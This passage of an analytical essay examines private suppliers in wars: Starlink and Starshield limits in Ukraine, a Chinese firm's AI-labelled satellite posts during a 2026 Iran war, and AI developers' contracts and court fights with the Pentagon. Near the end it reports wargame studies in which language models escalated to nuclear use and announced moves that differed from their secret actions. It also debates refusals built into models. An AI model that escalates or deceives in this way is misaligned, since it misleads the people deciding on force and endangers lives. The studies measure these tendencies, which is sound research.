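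A geofence could not solve this. Eurocom's *Блокада на Starlink за Русия* (2026), a Bulgarian report, points out that the two armies were often close together in contested districts, so switching off an area would have cut off both. Blocking all occupied territory would also have hurt Ukraine. Starlink did not work inside Russia, but it worked in much of the occupied area, partly because Ukraine had asked for that.

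In early February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government therefore introduced a whitelist, and unregistered terminals stopped working along the front. *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026) quotes an adviser to the defence minister who said that Russian command had collapsed and assaults had halted in many areas. The Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* reports more cautious assessments from the front. One officer said that Russian assaults had slowed, the chief of staff of the Azov Corps saw no difference yet, and a drone operator expected the block to give Ukraine "a few weeks". Some Ukrainian units also lost service because they had not registered their terminals in time. One officer wrote that two of her combat positions had no communications until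 her unit brought in another system.

With this block, SpaceX helped Ukraine against Russia, at Ukraine's request and in line with American law. Critics of the Crimea refusal had wanted this kind of cooperation. The block also shows that SpaceX can act against a particular user in a contested area, though it needed a registration campaign by the Ukrainian state to tell the two sides apart.

### The speed limit of October 2026

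By 2026 Ukraine's faster drones relied on Starshield, a version of Starlink that SpaceX developed for government and military customers. The American government buys the service and gives Ukraine access on largely classified terms. Starshield has some satellites of its own but uses the much larger Starlink network as its backbone.

In the early hours of 14 October, Ukrainian terminals began losing their connection when they moved faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. The army had received no warning, and some missions failed. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) cites a Ukrainian military source who said that ordinary Starlink terminals work on drones up to the same speed, so somebody may simply have applied the civilian speed limit to Starshield, the military service.

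The limit badly affected air defence. Russia's jet-powered attack drones fly at roughly 330 to 600 kilometres an hour, according to Sega's *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (2026), and an interceptor capped at 160 cannot catch them. President Volodymyr Zelensky said specialists had tested terminals at 180 kilometres an hour in the European Union without interruption, which, if true, makes a general fault unlikely.

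The United States was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop bombing Russian oil refineries, because fuel prices were high before the November midterm elections. Accounts of who imposed the limit contradict one another:

- Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House. In their account, which appears in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, Pentagon leaders received a message that the service had to slow down. Another senior official said that President Trump had made no such request.
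- Musk said that the government owns and controls Starshield, so the military and ultimately the president decide on any limits.
- The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk himself gave the order. Sources told CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* the same thing, and said that he had first talked to officials several times to find out what the president thought.
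- Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that the Pentagon had issued no directive and that Starlink could make such decisions under its terms of service.
- Trump said that he was not involved and did not know who had done it.

Some of these accounts can be reconciled. UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026), which summarizes the Journal's report, says that Musk contacted several senior officials, and by one account the president too, before the limit began. Musk may have concluded that the administration would welcome a limit, or an official may have suggested one without telling the president. John Cornyn, a Republican senator, doubted that Musk would have acted without at least tacit White House agreement. On the present evidence, the government at least tolerated the limit, and someone in it may have ordered it.

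On 22 October, Trump said that Musk had restored access. Antena 3's *WSJ* reports that, according to American officials, Trump had telephoned Musk to ask for this and the system then began to work more normally. The Brussels Times' *Ukraine still reports issues with Starshield, despite Trump announcing restoration of access* cites a Ukrainian defence official who said the next day that signals were still being lost at 161 kilometres an hour. On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that connections were stable above 400 kilometres an hour.

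The limit returned in November, at about the time of talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in Abu Dhabi on the 10th and 11th. Zelensky said that Russian drones had got through because the interceptors were too slow. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that SpaceX told Ukraine there were no restrictions, only "some kind of technical issue". Zelensky did not believe it. By 28 November the limit applied only over Russian-occupied territory. UNIAN's *Обмеження швидкості Starshield призводить до значних втрат дронів* reports that Ukraine was losing extremely large numbers of strike drones there on some missions and cancelling others. These claims come from a government and army that wanted the limit lifted, but slower drones would predictably be easier to shoot down.

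Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, wrote to Musk on 20 November to ask whether SpaceX or an official had made the October change. He argued that owning the network does not entitle SpaceX to alter a service the government buys, and he threatened to withhold funding. Zelensky said that his generals and ministers took the limit as a message from the American government. Officials in Kyiv could see which company's network had changed, but they were even less able than Himes to tell who had asked for the change. The investigators in the railway example had the same problem.

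### Whether the Crimea refusal changed the war

Ukraine later attacked the fleet without Russia using nuclear weapons or the war spreading to other countries, the two outcomes that Musk's defenders can say were avoided. On 29 October 2022 it struck ships at Sevastopol with air and sea drones, and Russia responded by suspending an agreement on grain exports for four days. In August 2023 it seriously damaged a Russian warship at Novorossiysk (SBS, *'Ignorance and a big ego'*, 2023). These attacks are evidence against Musk's fear, but they are not conclusive because they damaged only a few ships at a time. Russia might have responded differently to losing most of a fleet in one night, in a month when it was already losing ground on land.

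Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Zelensky, made the opposite charge. He said that by saving the ships, Musk had let them go on firing cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities and killing civilians. Sevastopol's ships did launch such missiles, according to Axios' *Ukraine slams Musk for withholding internet service for attack on Russian navy*. A successful attack would probably have saved some lives, but how many depends on which ships it hit and how easily Russia could have fired from other ships, submarines or aircraft.

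There is little reason to think that the refusal prolonged the war. The armies were fighting mainly on land, and losing a large part of the Black Sea Fleet would not have driven Russia out of the Donbas. The refusal most likely denied Ukraine a chance at an impressive success and led to the deaths of some Ukrainians, while lowering a nuclear risk that was already small. The original decision to supply Starlink almost certainly affected the war more. Ukraine had no comparable alternative in 2022, and without Starlink its army would have had slower artillery and much less information.

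### Whether it was Musk's decision to make

A company is entitled to refuse to help sink a navy. Musk had not promised coverage at Sevastopol, no contract required it, and Russia had reason to treat the satellites as targets if they guided the attack. Others shared his fear of escalation. President Biden warned publicly of nuclear war that October, and Western governments were withholding long-range weapons from Ukraine, partly to avoid provoking Russia.

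But Musk was badly placed to judge the risk. According to SBS, citing CNN, his fear came from conversations with senior Russian officials, who had good reason to exaggerate what Russia would do. A head of government can compare such threats with intelligence about what the Russian army is preparing. The Ukrainians who would live with the consequences, whichever way he decided, had no way to hold him to account.

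The governments that let this happen bear much of the responsibility. For months Ukraine's army built its operations around a private service, paid for partly with American and Polish money, without an agreement on how the army could use it. Washington could have told Ukraine if it thought the attack too dangerous, or otherwise authorized the coverage and offered to protect SpaceX from the consequences. Musk could also have published a coverage map and clear terms, which would have let Ukraine plan around his refusal before it launched its boats.

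### Supplies that the seller can switch off

Laird could do nothing about the *Alabama* once she had left Liverpool, but SpaceX can turn off Starlink at any time. Every day that it leaves the service on, it is in effect deciding again to supply Ukraine. Russia can therefore blame the company and the American government for each attack that the network helps to guide, and neither can answer that the weapon is out of its control.

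The same control gives the supplier's government leverage over an ally in the middle of a war. An army can still use the shells in its warehouses after a government stops sending more, but it can't stockpile a satellite connection. Commanders may also scale back an operation they suspect will annoy Washington or Musk, even if nobody threatens to cut the service.

A supplier's remote control over its product can also limit harm. SpaceX could cut off Russian units that had obtained its terminals illegally, which no rifle maker can do with smuggled rifles, and it can reverse a mistaken restriction within minutes. AI developers have some of this power over models that run on their own servers. But a supplier can impose limits without announcing them, and a drone pilot may at first mistake a deliberate limit for jamming or a fault. Ukraine has tested its own guidance system and is working on satellites.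 Until it has a substitute for Starlink, its crews may again discover a new limit only when a drone loses its connection in flight.

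## MizarVision and the Iran war: an AI firm publishes the positions of foreign forces

MizarVision, a small private Chinese company, posted the positions of American aircraft, warships and air defences on social media before and after the Iran war began. The United States and Israel started the war on 28 February 2026 with an attack that the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. Unlike SpaceX, which could cut off either army's terminals, MizarVision could not control who used its work, because anyone could copy the posts. American intelligence officials concluded that Iran used them to plan strikes. If the officials are right, MizarVision helped one side in a war that China was staying out of.

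### How a labelled picture helps a missile planner

MizarVision, registered as Meentropy Technology, started in Hangzhou in 2021, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. The aviation news site FlightGlobal places its headquarters in Shanghai. The company owns no satellites. It obtains other companies' satellite images, combines them with the position signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, and uses AI to search for military equipment.

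A trained analyst used to pick out each aircraft among the thousands of objects in a picture of a large air base, identify its type and note its position. Software can now learn to do this from pictures that people have labelled. It looks for the same shapes in a new picture and names each match. Because the picture is aligned with a map, each label also has coordinates. According to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*, this cut the work from hours to minutes. Duveiller (2026) writes in *Vers un renseignement spatial accessible à tous ?* that MizarVision's software also finds hangars, fuel depots, missile batteries and radar sites, and counts aircraft as they come and go.

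In late February, MizarVision reported that seven E-3 radar aircraft were parked on the ramp at one Saudi base. Iran already knew where the main American bases were, but it was less likely to know this. With that information, a planner can aim at the parked aircraft rather than the runway. A planner who knows the location of a Patriot air defence battery can attack it first or try to avoid it.

The information goes out of date faster for some targets than for others. A fuel depot will still be there next month, but an aircraft may leave within the hour and a carrier can sail hundreds of kilometres in a day. On 28 February MizarVision used flight-tracking software to follow an American patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the Arabian Sea, and concluded that the aircraft was probably protecting the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. This narrowed down the ship's location, but not precisely enough to aim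 a missile at it.

### Posts before and during the war

MizarVision had been posting about the Lincoln and another carrier, the USS Gerald R. Ford, since at least 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. It used Weibo, a Chinese social network, and first posted on X on 24 February 2026, while American forces were gathering near Iran.

On 26 February MizarVision published pictures of aircraft on the Ford's deck and of the Lincoln apparently meeting a supply ship off Oman. The next day, about 24 hours before the attack on Iran began, it reported eleven F-22 stealth fighters at Ovda, an Israeli air base, four of them on the runway. That day it also showed dozens of American aircraft at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Within 48 hours Iran fired on that base and fatally wounded an American serviceman.

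The company kept publishing the positions of foreign forces after the war began. On 28 February it showed the Patriot batteries around al-Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the region. In March it mapped bomber flights from a British air base. Iran attacked several of the places in the company's posts, including al-Udeid and an American missile defence site in Jordan.

On 5 April the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that US defence intelligence believed Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using MizarVision's images to refine their missile and drone strikes.

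### Whether Iran used the posts

MizarVision's public, dated posts show that it published what it took to be American positions before Iran attacked some of them. The claim that Iran used the images rests on the assessment ABC reported. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* repeats the claim but cites ABC, so it is not independent confirmation. FlightGlobal wrote in the first days of the war that it was unclear whether Iran had used the images.

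The timing is weak evidence by itself. Prince Sultan and al-Udeid were obvious targets, and Iran would probably have attacked them even without MizarVision. Stronger evidence would be a missile that hit an empty parking place where an old MizarVision picture showed an aircraft. No such case has become public.

Iran's early targeting is also evidence against a large effect. American officials say in a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *U.S. links Chinese satellite imagery to Iranian strike that killed three troops*, that Iran often hit places with nothing important in them and that its aim improved over the summer. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, dates the improvement to March, when Iran fired less but concentrated on radars, refuelling aircraft and communications. He takes this as a sign of outside help. He may be right, but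 the help need not have come from MizarVision, because Iran had several other sources.

Iran's most important source of imagery was probably a satellite of its own. Duveiller cites a Financial Times report that the Revolutionary Guards bought a Chinese satellite, TEE-01B, in late 2024 for about $36.6 million. It can distinguish details of roughly 50 centimetres, compared with several metres for Iran's three declared Noor satellites. An F-22, which is about 19 metres long, spans about four pixels at five metres per pixel and is too blurred to identify, but at 50 centimetres per pixel it spans 38 and is recognizable. TEE-01B reportedly photographed American bases before and after the March strikes. The Washington Post reported that Russia was also giving Iran targeting information.

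Iran also had people who could do the analysis. In August the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a new round of sanctions accused an Iranian firm, Dadenegar, of supporting the military's targeting and assessing the damage afterwards, partly with commercial Chinese satellite images. The fact sheet did not mention MizarVision.

Someone in the Revolutionary Guards very likely looked at MizarVision's free, labelled pictures of American bases. The Guards may have used them to check images from their own satellite, TEE-01B, or to decide where to point it. But with that satellite, Russian help and their own analysts, they would probably have fought much the same war without MizarVision's pictures. If MizarVision escalated the war at all, it most likely did so by making a few strikes more accurate, and nobody has shown publicly which ones.

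### Where the pictures came from

MizarVision does not say who supplies its images. The South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, a group of Chinese scholars and former military officers, compared the pictures with satellite orbits and said that most came from American and European companies. Vantor, one of the two big American providers, said that it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet Labs, the other, said that MizarVision was not a customer and that Planet had found none of its own images among the wartime pictures. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote a letter citing reports that the images came partly from the European company Airbus. Airbus said the letter contained "many inaccuracies".

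Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute believes MizarVision buys many images from Jilin-1, a network of more than 150 satellites operated by the Chinese company Chang Guang. Others doubt that Jilin-1's images are sharp enough. MizarVision may also have bought Western images through a reseller, in which case the original provider could truthfully say it had never dealt with the firm.

The usefulness of the posts depends on the source of the images. A person in China's private defence industry told The Philadelphia Inquirer that MizarVision analyses publicly available Western images but cannot get American ones in real time. Images from Jilin-1 could be much more recent. The company's advertising is not reliable enough to settle which source it used, because it also claims to have tracked the American build-up against Venezuela months before US forces captured President Nicolás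 Maduro, yet analysts say the operation surprised Beijing.

### How independent the company was

MizarVision holds a certificate that firms need to supply the Chinese military, though it is not part of the military. IBTimes UK describes it as partly state-owned. China has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on private companies whose AI has military uses. Fedasiuk points out that a government can benefit from such firms and still deny responsibility for their actions, even if it ordered them. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks Chinese intelligence was under pressure after the surprise in Venezuela and had a reason to want companies to boast about what they could see.

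China's government denied any involvement. It said that Chinese companies must follow the law and that the images came from open sources, which it called normal market practice.

No public evidence shows that an official told MizarVision to publish the images, and the company had an obvious commercial reason to publish them. Accurate pictures of the world's most powerful military advertise MizarVision's software to other militaries. Publishing was also a poor way for Beijing to help Iran secretly, because it could have sent better pictures privately without showing the Americans which aircraft they needed to move. China was calling for a ceasefire and wanted to look like a peacemaker, which visible help to Iran could have undermined.

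The state still had more influence over the firm than the word "private" suggests. The posts appeared for weeks on Weibo, where Chinese censors routinely delete material the government dislikes, so the government at least tolerated them. Neither that toleration nor a shareholding is legally enough to make the posts acts of the Chinese state.

### Planet Labs withholds its images

Planet Labs, based in California, instead restricted access to its images. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that Planet and Vantor had agreed to US government requests to limit, delay or indefinitely withhold images of the region. The restrictions began less than two weeks into the war. In April Planet stopped supplying the public with images of the conflict zone and applied the rule retroactively from 9 March. According to The Watch, the Pentagon had feared that the images would give adversaries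 "tactical leverage".

These requests came from the American government, which is the companies' biggest customer and also licenses their satellites. Planet could in principle have refused, but it would have risked a great deal of business. On the public evidence, the American government played a larger part in Planet's silence than the Chinese government did in MizarVision's posts.

The restrictions also made it difficult or impossible for reporters to keep using such images to investigate attacks on civilian buildings and check both sides' claims about damage. Bill Greer of Common Space, a nonprofit satellite service, complained that Iran was still getting the data it needed from Chinese companies while the public was "getting cut out". Withholding images from an army works only if it has no other supplier, and China has more than 640 commercial satellites of this sort.

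### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

Space law holds governments responsible for private companies more strictly than the general rules do. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a state is internationally responsible for its "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private firm carries them out. The state must also authorize and supervise private activities. China therefore cannot avoid responsibility for Chang Guang's satellites by saying the company acted on its own.

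This rule is harder to apply to MizarVision. The company works on the ground with pictures already taken by others' satellites, and analyzing pictures of Saudi Arabia from an office in Hangzhou is not obviously an activity in outer space. If the pictures came from Jilin-1, China was responsible for the satellites that took them, but not necessarily for the labels added later. If they came from an American company's satellite, the United States had the duty to supervise the space activity.

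Article VI can arguably be read more broadly, because taking a picture, sending it to the ground and identifying what is in it are steps in making a single product. Under a narrower reading, a state could escape the article by having one company take the picture and another identify what is in it. James Bulloch kept the *Alabama*'s hull and guns separate for much the same reason. Villanueva (2026), in *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence*, warns that Article VI does not make every commercial image an act of a state. Even if the article covered MizarVision, the United States would still have to show that publishing the pictures broke some rule, and states have long photographed each other's bases from orbit.

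The law of neutrality does not settle the matter either. Under a Hague Convention, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using telegraph and telephone cables on its territory, even if a private company owns them. China could argue that satellite images are the modern equivalent. Villanueva partly accepts this argument but sees a difference, because a cable company may not know what is in the messages it carries, while an imaging firm can itself produce the military information.

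He suggests six questions for telling ordinary publishing from military support: how close the company is to the state, what it supplies, whether it made the product for a particular war, whether an army builds it into its operations, whether only one side gets it, and what the company knows about its use. The second and third count against MizarVision. Open publication counts in its favour, though less so after April, when the company could read reports that Iran was using its work.

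### Sanctions and the summits

American commanders could respond by moving their forces. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that adversaries were giving Iran information and that "ultimately we move things around".

On 8 May the State Department imposed sanctions on MizarVision, Chang Guang and a third Chinese company, Earth Eye, which had sold Iran TEE-01B. According to the department's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Earth Eye provided images to Iran and Chang Guang collected images to meet Iranian requests, but MizarVision only "published open-source images" of American military activity. The department sanctioned MizarVision on the legal ground that it had assisted Iran, though the document describes no dealings between the company and Iran.

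Sanctions block a company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with it. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* expected them to have little real effect. Liu reported in *Chinese company that tracked US bombers over Iran wears sanctions with pride* that MizarVision put a screenshot of the sanctions notice in a recruitment advertisement. China's foreign ministry objected that unilateral sanctions had no basis in international law, but Trump still went to Beijing the following week.

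In September US officials made a more serious accusation, though not against MizarVision by name. They told The Wall Street Journal that Chinese entities, which they would not name, had supplied Iran with sharp images of Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan before and after an Iranian missile strike on 17 July. The missiles hit the base's sleeping quarters, killing three American soldiers and wounding four. These were the first American deaths since a ceasefire in April. According to The Times of Israel's *Chinese entities gave Iran satellite images before deadly strike on US base*, the officials did not go as far as accusing Beijing of taking part. Chinese officials demanded proof.

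Trump played down the reported link to Chinese satellite intelligence, saying, "They basically do what we do" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Chinese satellite intel linked to Iranian strikes that killed three American soldiers*). Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had said in July that nothing China had done had changed the course of the war. Trump was expecting Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September but would not say whether he would raise the strike with him.

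Neither MizarVision's posts nor the deaths in Jordan led to military escalation between the United States and China. The dispute was limited to sanctions, private protests and denials. Trump wanted good relations with Xi, and his officials avoided public confrontations that might spoil the summit. They also had no limited military option against MizarVision, because bombing its office, unlike bombing an Iranian ground station, would have meant attacking China.

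Washington also has reason to be careful about making China answer for every labelled picture that helped Iran. Commercial satellite pictures have reportedly helped Ukraine find targets, and Russia could make the same demand of the United States.

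## AI models in American military planning: what the developers control

The American military buys AI models directly from the companies that make them. It reportedly used at least one, Anthropic's Claude, in the war with Iran. The American and Israeli governments started that war, and American officers ordered the American strikes, so no AI developer triggered it. A developer might still have made the war more or less violent by refusing to allow some military uses of its model, or through the model's advice.

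### Who supplies what

American commanders chose many of their targets in Iran with the Maven Smart System, a program made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 and searched drone footage for militants' hideouts. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. When an officer clicks on a target, the program suggests which unit should attack it, from which direction and with which weapon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that commanders used to consult "eight or nine systems" for this.

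Claude became part of Maven in late 2024. An officer can ask the combined system for a list of missile batteries or radar stations, ranked by importance. After an attack, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed contracts directly with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, worth up to $200 million each, to develop AI agents for national security work (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, Anthropic was ahead of the others on secret networks, where Claude was one of the few models available, largely through Maven.

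The contracts were secret until The Intercept sued for them and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a much closer relationship than a software sale. The companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats to help them develop their products. In return, they would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast the risks of future models and join officials in simulated crises. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries".

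The Pentagon was therefore paying AI companies for the kind of warning that Mulliner had sent the Admiralty without being asked. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objected that developers' forecasts have so far had little evidence behind them and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race. She would prefer independent assessors. The developers know their own models best, but that qualifies them less to judge what a foreign army intends.

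### What the models did in the Iran war

Named officials have confirmed that AI helped American forces choose targets. At a Palantir conference on 12 March, Stanley described Maven's role. The day before, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI tools let his staff sift "vast amounts of data in seconds". The White House said American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

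The evidence about Claude is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Cooper's command had used it in the bombardment for intelligence assessment, target identification and simulated battles. The report relied on unnamed sources, and later articles mostly repeat it. Its account is plausible because Claude was already part of Maven and the military could not have removed it in a few days. But nobody has published any officer's prompts to Claude during the war or its responses.

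On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played a part. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether his company's tools had been used in the strike.

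His answer suggests that a developer may learn little about how its model is used on a secret network. In the spring of 2026, hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified work because they feared that the military could use Google's AI harmfully without anyone at the company finding out.

### The two limits Anthropic would not drop

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers, according to a court petition summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That September, during talks about wider use of Claude, the Pentagon insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that operate without a human.

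The talks collapsed in February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. OpenAI reportedly finalized an agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day before the attack on Iran. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". Hegseth sent Anthropic the formal notices on 4 March, during the first week of the war.

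By May the Pentagon had agreements with several more suppliers. The Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) counts eight companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, whose AI the military could put to "lawful operational use" on secret networks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said each company's restrictions were open to negotiation. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that one contract required human oversight when the AI acted fully or partly on its own, citing an unnamed person who spoke to the Associated Press.

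OpenAI announced much the same limits as Anthropic, which makes the quarrel with Anthropic harder to understand. OpenAI said its contract forbids using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons and for "high-stakes automated decisions". One explanation is that OpenAI's limits are weaker than they sound. Amodei called the contract "80% safety theater" in a leaked memo, and legal experts quoted in The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* doubted that such promises mean much without explicit exceptions in the contract. Another explanation, which may also be true, is that officials were angry with Anthropic for criticizing them in public, as a federal judge later found.

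The records that The Intercept obtained do not settle how much the developers control. OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The documents from Google and xAI contain no such section, but this may mean little because the government has not yet released their contracts for secret networks. The amendment also lets OpenAI send its engineers to work with military commands, including those running a war. These engineers could see much more than Amodei could from San Francisco, though secrecy rules might stop them from telling the company what they saw.

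### The clause about refusals

One version of OpenAI's contract, an update labelled P00003, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom decline a military request (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day.

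OpenAI says that the version with this phrase was a draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final contract does not contain it. The Pentagon agrees. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, and a few hours later told the reporters to disregard that. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, so it is not a disinterested party.)

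Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for the clause. A developer can limit how a model is used through a contract or by training the model to refuse certain requests. Trained refusals still work on a network that the company cannot see, so a military that wants to decide for itself which lawful tasks to give the model has good reason to want them removed.

### Two courts, two answers

The dispute continued in two courts after the March order blocking the label, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin of San Francisco struck down one of the designations as a violation of Anthropic's right to free speech. She found that the government had wanted "to make a public example" of the company and could give no basis for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

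On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks it considered necessary and authorized. The law covers suppliers who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, building limits into a product counts as manipulating it. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that its intentions did not matter.

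Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law was meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own work and its contractors' work, but other agencies may still buy it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had extended a law against hostile foreigners to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major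 pro-government rulings since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by then.

### Who should set the limits

The government argues that elected officials and the officers under them decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier which decides for itself whether to allow some lawful uses is trying to "seize veto power" over them. Commanders also need to know before a battle what their equipment will do. A model that declines a lawful request during an operation could lead to deaths, much as Ukraine's interceptor crews lost drones when Starlink disconnected them. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said more bluntly on television in November that the Pentagon's suppliers are mostly weapons developers, so a product they cannot use to develop weapons is a risk to the supply chain.

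Anthropic accepts that the military, not a company, must make operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei's reply that the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas". On this view, the company was declining to sell its product for two purposes, not asking to approve each strike. Amodei said that today's models are too unreliable to control weapons on their own, which a developer is well placed to know. He argued that surveillance law has gaps, since the government can buy commercial data about Americans in bulk. A promise to obey the law would leave those gaps open.

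The Pentagon had good reason not to depend on Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September the Pentagon still had classified work to move to other models and planned to finish by October. A supplier that takes seven months to replace could do serious damage if it changed its mind during a war. Anthropic's line between a general use and an operational decision is also not always clear. If missiles arrive faster than a person can react, an officer who lets the system fire by itself is both making an operational decision and using an autonomous weapon.

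But this only justifies hiring other suppliers, which the Pentagon did within days. It does not justify barring defence contractors from using Claude in their own Pentagon work, when Anthropic had stated its limits openly and is not known to have interrupted the service during the war. Anthropic probably has the better case on the label, and the government on the principle that a company should not make the final decision about how an army fights. Congress could settle that question by deciding which military uses of AI to forbid, whoever supplies the model. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

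### Models in simulated crises

A developer could also escalate a war without meaning to, if its model tended to recommend force. For example, a staff officer might ask the model for options, and the model might rank an air strike first. The strike would then reach the general as one of three courses of action, and no single step would look like a decision by the company. Researchers have tried to measure this tendency by testing models in fictional crises.

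In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) gave models control of imaginary countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are long out of date. In October 2025, Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested how three later models chose targets in 90 simulated conflicts. All three attacked civilian objects, with breach rates of 16.7 to 66.7 percent.

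In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally, the software replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

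| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached full nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, although the model had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once. Losing models sometimes reduced their violence but never picked any of the eight options that involved a concession. The other side de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes.

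GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all of those games against the other two models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of the time. A test without time pressure might therefore make a model look much safer than it would be in a real crisis. Payne admits that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

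The games also encouraged aggression. Some prompts told a model that it led a declining power, or that its chance to act might not come again, and every game ended with a winner. The models played heads of state, without a cabinet that could overrule them or a population they could lose. A model that fires nuclear weapons to win such a game might give quite different advice to a colonel who asks it to compare two plans.

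### The same question five times

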